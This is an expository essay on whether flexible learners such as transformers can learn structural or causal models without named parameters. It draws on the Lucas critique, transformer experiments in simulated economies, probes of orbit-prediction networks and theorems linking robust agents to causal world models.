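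In Steinhardt's example, people prefer cold drinks on warm days, but the data do not include the temperature. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of customers choose iced tea over hot tea on warm days and 10% do on cold days. In a standard choice model, the probability of choosing iced tea is 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is how much more the customer values it. The true d is about 2.2 on warm days and −2.2 on cold ones. If half the days are warm, iced tea's overall share is 50%, and a model without temperature estimates d as zero. This estimate matches average sales exactly but implies that customers are indifferent, although most of them have a strong preference on any given day. If 80% of days became warm, the share would rise to 74%, but the model would still predict 50%.

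If the data include sunscreen sales, the model may also treat buying sunscreen as a sign of a lasting taste for cold drinks. Steinhardt calls it a "notational sleight of hand" to assume that z is a person's utility because the designer has named it so. He is mainly concerned with AI systems that infer people's values from their behaviour, for example by watching an expert driver, but the same warning applies to a feature that a researcher has labelled "honesty".

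Steinhardt proposes judging z by whether it leads to good predictions in many situations, including ones that interventions would create. Any aspect of z that could affect behaviour in one of those situations would then have to be right. He admits it is less clear how to train a model this way, since nobody observes most of those situations.

One commenter on Steinhardt's essay argued that the real problem is limited data, because even a correctly specified model can fail when data are scarce. This is partly right, but more data of the same kind may not help, because the data must also identify the hidden variable. In the epidemic model, for instance, early case counts could not identify how long people stay infectious.

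Another reader pointed out that a capable learner would try other models until one fitted, rather than keep fitting a straight line to an obvious curve. This works when the misfit is visible, but not when two models fit equally well, as with Sargent's two equations, or when the missing variable leaves no trace in the data. A third reader doubted that anyone could write down a well-specified model of human behaviour at all, which makes Steinhardt's warning more relevant.

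The most direct criticism of the remedy was that counterfactual predictions also require a correct model, so they do not avoid misspecification. The critic added that a correlation can hold in many situations without being causal. For example, siblings' eye colours are correlated because they share a cause in their parents' genes. Testing z across many situations can therefore expose a wrong value, but passing the tests shows only that z is right in the respects tested.

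## Whether predictive models learn structure without named parameters

Steinhardt proposed judging a hidden variable by the predictions it leads to. One could go further and drop the search for structural parameters. Economists wanted them in order to predict the effects of new policies, and a network with a billion unlabelled weights would meet the same need if it could make those predictions.

The test is to train a model under some regimes and have it predict under another. In the Lucas example, output responds to last year's price level with a coefficient of −2r, where r measures how long price movements persist under the central bank's policy. Data with r = 0.9 can teach a model that the coefficient is −1.8, but not how it depends on r. Suppose the model receives r as an input and also trains on data with r = 0.7, where the coefficient is −1.4. It might learn −2r and correctly predict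 −1.0 for r = 0.5, even if none of its weights equals 2. But it might instead learn

−2r + 5(r − 0.9)(r − 0.7)

which fits both training regimes exactly. At r = 0.8 this formula gives −1.65, close to the true −1.6, but at r = 0.5 it gives −0.6. Success in a new regime is therefore much better evidence if that regime lies outside the range of the training regimes.

### A transformer in a simulated economy

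In *Can a Transformer "Learn" Economic Relationships?*, Gupta and Imas ran a version of this test with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They simulated data from a New Keynesian model, a DSGE model in which firms adjust their prices slowly, and then tested the transformer on parameter values that were not used in training. Across 50 simulated periods, its forecasts of output, inflation and the interest rate nearly matched the true values. The forecasts followed the turning points but slightly understated the size of the most extreme peaks and troughs.

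Predicting the economy's response to a single shock was harder. Gupta and Imas tested three shocks: a change in the economy's natural interest rate, a rise in costs and a change in monetary policy. The transformer's predictions generally had the right direction at first and roughly the right size in the long run. In between, they oscillated too much and sometimes had the wrong sign, so a central bank relying on them might have expected inflation to rise in a quarter when it would fall.

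A linear regression on past values of the variables had a mean squared error about ten times as large and greatly overestimated the initial effect of a shock. Gupta and Imas concluded that such networks weaken the Lucas critique in practice but do not eliminate it, and that economists could come to see structure as "something which can be learned, rather than assumed". The essay *Economists are becoming scaling-pilled* welcomed this as another case where general methods with more computation beat hand-built knowledge, as in chess.

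However, the transformer had received the model's parameters and the shocks as inputs, as Gupta and Imas acknowledged after readers commented. *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, a 2025 post on the blog Why Macro, explains that a DSGE model is a function of its parameters and past shocks, so the transformer only had to approximate a known function from examples. An economist studying a real economy has neither input. The linear regression also lacked both, so its larger error partly reflects missing information.

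The post also points out that the test and training parameters came from the same distribution, so the test is more like r = 0.8 than r = 0.5 in the example above. When Apoorva Lal reran the experiment with parameters further outside the training range, both the forecasts and the response paths got worse.

Gupta and Imas then trained a transformer on the outcomes alone and compared it with a Kalman filter, a standard method for inferring a system's hidden state from noisy observations. The transformer had a much lower error. But according to the Why Macro post, the filter had to learn the structure from only one series of data, so its higher error was to be expected and is little evidence about new policies. The experiments show that a transformer can imitate a structural model over a range of parameters, which is useful, but they don't show that it could discover one from a real economy's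 history.

### Recombining the parts under a new policy

*DSGE as a Structured World Model* (Xu, 2026) gives a condition under which a learned model would still work after a change of policy. Suppose the economy's next state depends on its current state, a policy action and a shock, and the policy rule chooses the action from the current state. A model can predict under a new rule by swapping in that rule if it has learned the effects of states and actions separately, but not if it has learned only their combined result.

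For example, suppose interest adds 2% a year to a government's debt and the government repays 12% of the debt each year. A debt of 100 then becomes 102 − 12 = 90. If the government cuts repayments to 5%, the debt becomes 97, but a model that has learned only "debt falls by 10%" still predicts 90. Recording the repayments doesn't help as long as they are always 12% of the debt. The equations

next debt = 1.02 × debt − repayment

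next debt = 0.9 × debt

fit such data equally well, and only the first gives 97 under the new rule.

Xu notes that substituting the new policy rule gives exact predictions only for quantities that past decisions have already fixed, such as debt or the stock of machinery. Prices and spending also depend on what people expect future policy to be, so predicting them requires solving the structural model again under the new rule.

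Xu also built a benchmark of eight simulated economies, the largest being the European Central Bank's 230-variable model. Each learner predicts the next period's variables from the current ones and the coming shocks. The table gives the prediction errors after a policy change, relative to the variables' normal spread. "Varied data" means the same number of observations, simulated under many policies and with some very large shocks.

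| Change of policy | Transformer, one policy | Transformer, varied data | Linear, one policy | Linear, varied data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher and more persistent government spending | 2.91 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| More generous unemployment benefits | 4.23 | 0.15 | 5.68 | 0.02 |
| Lower cost of starting a firm | 15.11 | 0.30 | 18.88 | 0.03 |
| Central bank responds twice as strongly to inflation | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
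| The same in the 230-variable model | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

The first three policies push the economy into unfamiliar states, where learners trained under one policy fail badly. A stricter central bank keeps the economy close to states in the training data, so there is little error for more varied data to remove. The simple linear model improves at least as much with varied data as the transformer does, which suggests that the range of the data matters more here than the sophistication of the learner.

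Xu cautions that these results do not show that learners can extrapolate to a policy unlike any in training, because the test policies fell within the range covered by the varied data. The benchmark does not yet include results from a stricter test that withholds a whole band of policies. It also does not compare the simulated data with equally varied data from a source that contains no economic theory, so the benefit could come from variety alone. Economic structure did not always help. In the economy with the spending change, a linear approximation to the structural model had about twice the error of a small neural network after very large shocks.

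In studies of real behaviour, structural models have also done better than flexible learners when the setting changed. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, reviews a 2024 study by Andrews and colleagues of how people value lotteries. Flexible learners predicted better than economic models within a given setting. The economic models predicted better in a new setting, but only if it involved different lotteries. Liang also cites a 2019 study in which structural models produced better recommendations than flexible learners for cash-transfer programmes in new places, but considers it an open question how widely this pattern holds.

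### Orbits without forces

It is easier to check whether a network has learned the right structure in planetary motion, because physicists know the law that governs it. Kepler could predict the planets' positions by describing their orbits as ellipses. Newton explained the ellipses by gravity, which also explains things the ellipses do not cover, such as the tides.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the orbits of 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predicted positions explained more than 99.99% of the variance. To find out what it had learned, they briefly retrained it on small datasets for new tasks and tested how it extrapolated. In 100 of these tasks, the right answer was a linear function of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities, which determine motion in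 Newton's theory. A network that relied on those quantities should give similar answers for orbits where they are similar. This network's answers often differed between such orbits, and were often close for orbits that had little in common.

Vafa and colleagues also retrained the network to predict the force between a planet and its sun. They analyzed its predictions with symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. For five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)). Three of the five did not contain the distance. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

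The comparison is not quite fair, because the force formula requires the planet's mass, which the comparison model received directly and about which the orbits contain little information. Gravity pulls harder on a heavier planet, but the planet is also harder to move, so its orbit barely depends on its own mass. This difference could explain some of the errors, but not the formulas that leave out the distance, which can be calculated from the positions.

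Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such networks instead keep the information they need to predict what comes next and lose some of the rest. Networks trained on records of games predicted a legal next move about 90% of the time or more. Vafa and colleagues then retrained networks to reconstruct the board from the moves. The reconstructed boards often contained errors, yet they frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true boards.

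Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure with orbits partly to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn from scratch that neighbouring bins are close together. It learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues fed a transformer continuous coordinates instead, and added noise in training to make it robust to its own errors. They then varied how many past positions it could use. For short time steps, Newton's law implies approximately

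next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

so two positions are enough if the network can work out the acceleration, which is force divided by mass.

The table shows how well a linear formula could read physical quantities from the network's activations, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
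| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given two past positions, the network computed something like Newton's force, and given 100, it computed Kepler's ellipse. Part of this follows from the equation, since a network must in effect find the acceleration to predict accurately from two positions. More importantly, the network that computed the ellipse made better predictions, because many past positions help to average out noise. Choosing the more accurate network would therefore have favored the one further from the mechanism. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would cope better with situations unlike its training data. To identify what each network computed, they had to know which quantities to look for.

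These experiments show that nearly perfect prediction on familiar data is compatible with two different internal descriptions, as it was with Sargent's two equations. The networks are small by current standards, and the experiments do not show that larger ones must fail.

### When adapting requires a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that if an agent makes good decisions after many different changes to its environment, those decisions contain enough information to reconstruct a causal model of the environment. The proof doesn't require looking inside the agent.

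The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent must decide whether to issue a flood warning, and scores 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. We want to know the probability p of a flood if someone opens the dam. We tell the agent that with probability m someone will open the dam, and that otherwise someone will prevent any flood. The probability of a flood is then mp, so the best decision is to warn when mp exceeds one half. If the agent starts to warn at m = 0.625, then p must be 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. Richens and Everitt repeat this with other changes to the environment to recover the causal graph and its probabilities for every variable that affects the agent's score.

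The theorem makes four main assumptions:

- The agent adapts to changes in any of the relevant variables, including ones it cannot observe, and to random mixtures of those changes.
- The agent knows what has changed. (An agent that adapts without being told could simply ignore the information, so the result covers it too.)
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
- The agent's decision does not affect the environment variables that determine its score.

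If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction is slightly wrong and may omit weak causal links. For small shortfalls, the error grows in proportion to the shortfall. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to make good decisions after such changes.

The last assumption excludes a central bank, whose decisions change the economy it is trying to steer. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to hold without that assumption. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related result for agents that act on their environment over many steps. If an agent does well enough on a sufficiently varied set of goals, its choices contain a predictive model of how the environment responds. The bound on the model's error halves when the goals require four times as much planning. The original proof required an agent that can observe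 everything relevant. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents with incomplete information and to less general agents.

These theorems do not show that any existing network adapts this well, or that training will produce one that does. Richens and Everitt write that adapting to new data contains "a hidden causal discovery problem", and they stress that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not identify. Suppose a system predicts a disease from a symptom. To adapt when the disease becomes more common, the system must use the fact that the disease causes the symptom and not the reverse, but past records of the two do not generally determine which causes which.

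The reconstructed model also doesn't have to be a separate part of the network. In the flood example, the 0.8 comes from querying the agent, and no weight has to equal 0.8. The theorem therefore supports the idea that a model can learn structure without named parameters, but only for a model that already passes a very demanding version of the test. An agent that adapts to a narrower range of changes may contain only part of the causal model.

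### One model for many kinds of choice

*Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour* (Aguiar, 2026) tests a milder kind of transfer, between different decisions by the same person. Economists usually model choices about risk, delay, losses and sharing with separate parameters. Aguiar uses a network that Google trained on artificial data tables and does not change its weights.

The data came from 1,000 American adults who filled in 26 lists of choices. In a list about delay, for example, each row offers a payment now or a later one, on terms that change from row to row. The row where a person switches shows how much waiting matters to them. Aguiar hid one person's choices in one domain and had the network predict them from that person's other choices and from 100 other people's answers in the hidden domain. The network's average error was 17% lower than the error from guessing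 the typical answer. The improvement disappeared when Aguiar shuffled the visible choices between people, so it came from consistency within each person's choices.

Aguiar then replaced the network's final prediction step with a much simpler economic model, in which a single utility function ranks the possible answers in every domain.

| Prediction | Share within two rows of the true answer |
|---|---|
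| Typical answer | 40.4% |
| Common utility function | 65.8% |
| Common utility function, fitted without the hidden domain | 63.2% |
| The network's own prediction | 71.0% |

The utility function kept 85% of the network's improvement on Aguiar's main measure of error, and 78% when Aguiar fitted the function without any answers from the hidden domain. In both cases the network still had the 100 other people's answers.

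This experiment is a good example of separating a learned representation from an economic model that uses it. But the utility function's inputs are random mixtures of the network's activations, so its coefficients do not correspond to familiar quantities such as patience or risk aversion. The experiment changed the type of question but not the conditions under which people answered. Aguiar therefore describes the network's fixed weights as a response to one concern behind the Lucas critique, but "not by itself policy invariance". Policy invariance would also require the network's representation to stay stable when payoffs or information change.

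### Many mechanisms behind the same data

In *Position* (2026), McCormick argues that researchers who want to discover mechanisms should look for better assumptions and data before building more complex models. The argument has four steps:

1. Scientists usually observe stand-ins for the causes that interest them. Nineteenth-century doctors could record foul smells and outbreaks of disease, but not germs.
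2. Different combinations of a hidden mechanism and a way of measuring it can produce exactly the same data. Bad air and germs both predicted more disease near sewage.
3. With many variables, the data occupy only a small part of the possible combinations. Mechanisms that agree there can disagree sharply elsewhere, for instance after an intervention.
4. If two mechanisms fit equally well but give different answers to a question, no method that sees only the data can be reliable under both.

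Suppose two mechanisms produce the same distribution of data, but a drug helps under one and harms under the other. Any method applied to the data then returns "helps" with the same probability in both cases. If that probability is 70%, the method is wrong 70% of the time when the drug harms and 30% of the time when it helps. The two error rates always sum to 100%, so the larger one is at least 50%.

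To support the second step, McCormick proves that one can relabel a hidden variable S as, say, log S and adjust the measurement process to compensate. But relabelling alone does not change any prediction about things we can observe. The serious cases are like the sewage example, where the mechanisms imply different outcomes if a city cleaned its water but not its air.

McCormick adds that language models make the problem worse by turning a set of possible explanations into one fluent story. The paper leaves open the empirical question of how often they do this.

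In response to objections, McCormick agrees that larger datasets will eventually select the true mechanism if the new data come from new settings, interventions or closer measurements, but not if they are just more data of the same kind. McCormick grants that the simplest explanation may usually be right, but argues that a preference for simplicity is then an identifying assumption, and that researchers should state it and say what would prove it wrong. Averaging many models does not solve the problem, because they can all agree on the data and all be wrong about an intervention. McCormick accepts that partial evidence is often enough for useful science and policy, provided that nobody presents it as a discovered mechanism.

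The most important objection is that a mechanism only has to be right for the question at hand, which McCormick also accepts. If every mechanism that fits the data predicts the same effect of a policy, a government does not need to know which one is true, much as Marschak observed about structural parameters. A network without named parameters could then be a good guide. But someone has to show that the mechanisms agree, and they cannot do so from the network's accuracy on past data.

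### What new regimes and interventions add

McCormick illustrates the value of new data with Mendel's peas. Crossing two hybrid plants gives round yellow, round green, wrinkled yellow and wrinkled green peas in the ratio 9:3:3:1. Mendel explained this ratio by hereditary factors that each parent passes on. Two biased coin flips that ignore the parents would also explain it, with a 3/4 chance of round and a 3/4 chance of yellow, since 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16. More peas from the same cross would not distinguish the two explanations. Crossing a hybrid with a wrinkled green plant would, because Mendel's theory predicts equal numbers of all four types, while the coin flips still predict 9:3:3:1.

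McCormick also trained small neural networks, 60 for each kind of data, to predict the result of this second cross. Among the most accurate networks, the average disagreement in the predicted probabilities was 0.095 after training on the first cross alone and 0.029 after training on several labelled crosses. The improvement came from running the right experiment rather than from a better learner, because the labelled crosses included the second cross and the networks no longer had to extrapolate.

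In the debt example, a single unusual year would be enough to distinguish the equation that includes repayments from the one that doesn't. If the government repays 20 instead of 12 on a debt of 100, the debt becomes 82, while the equation without repayments still predicts 90. A flexible model trained on a few such years could predict the effect of smaller repayments without a parameter labeled as the interest rate. But if lenders charge more when they expect slower repayment, a single unusual year under the old repayment rule will not show how the interest rate would change. The model would need data from periods when lenders expected a different rule.

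Real economies provide few such periods, so some researchers simulate them. Chib and Tan (2025), in a paper also called *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, trained a transformer on a mixture of real American data and millions of artificial histories from an estimated DSGE model. The Why Macro post reports that 90% of the mixture was artificial. The transformer's forecasts from 2017 onwards reflected the tendency of interest rates near zero to stay there, although the real data contained few periods of near-zero rates. But the transformer was not good at predicting when rates would rise again, and it predicted extreme deflation with high confidence just before the largest rise in inflation since the 1980s.

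Forecasts like these show the risk of relying on variety in simulated data, although they do not test a new policy rule. The named parameters are now in the simulator instead of the network. If the simulator misrepresents how people respond to a new policy, the network will learn the wrong response, and more simulated data will only make it reproduce that response more consistently.
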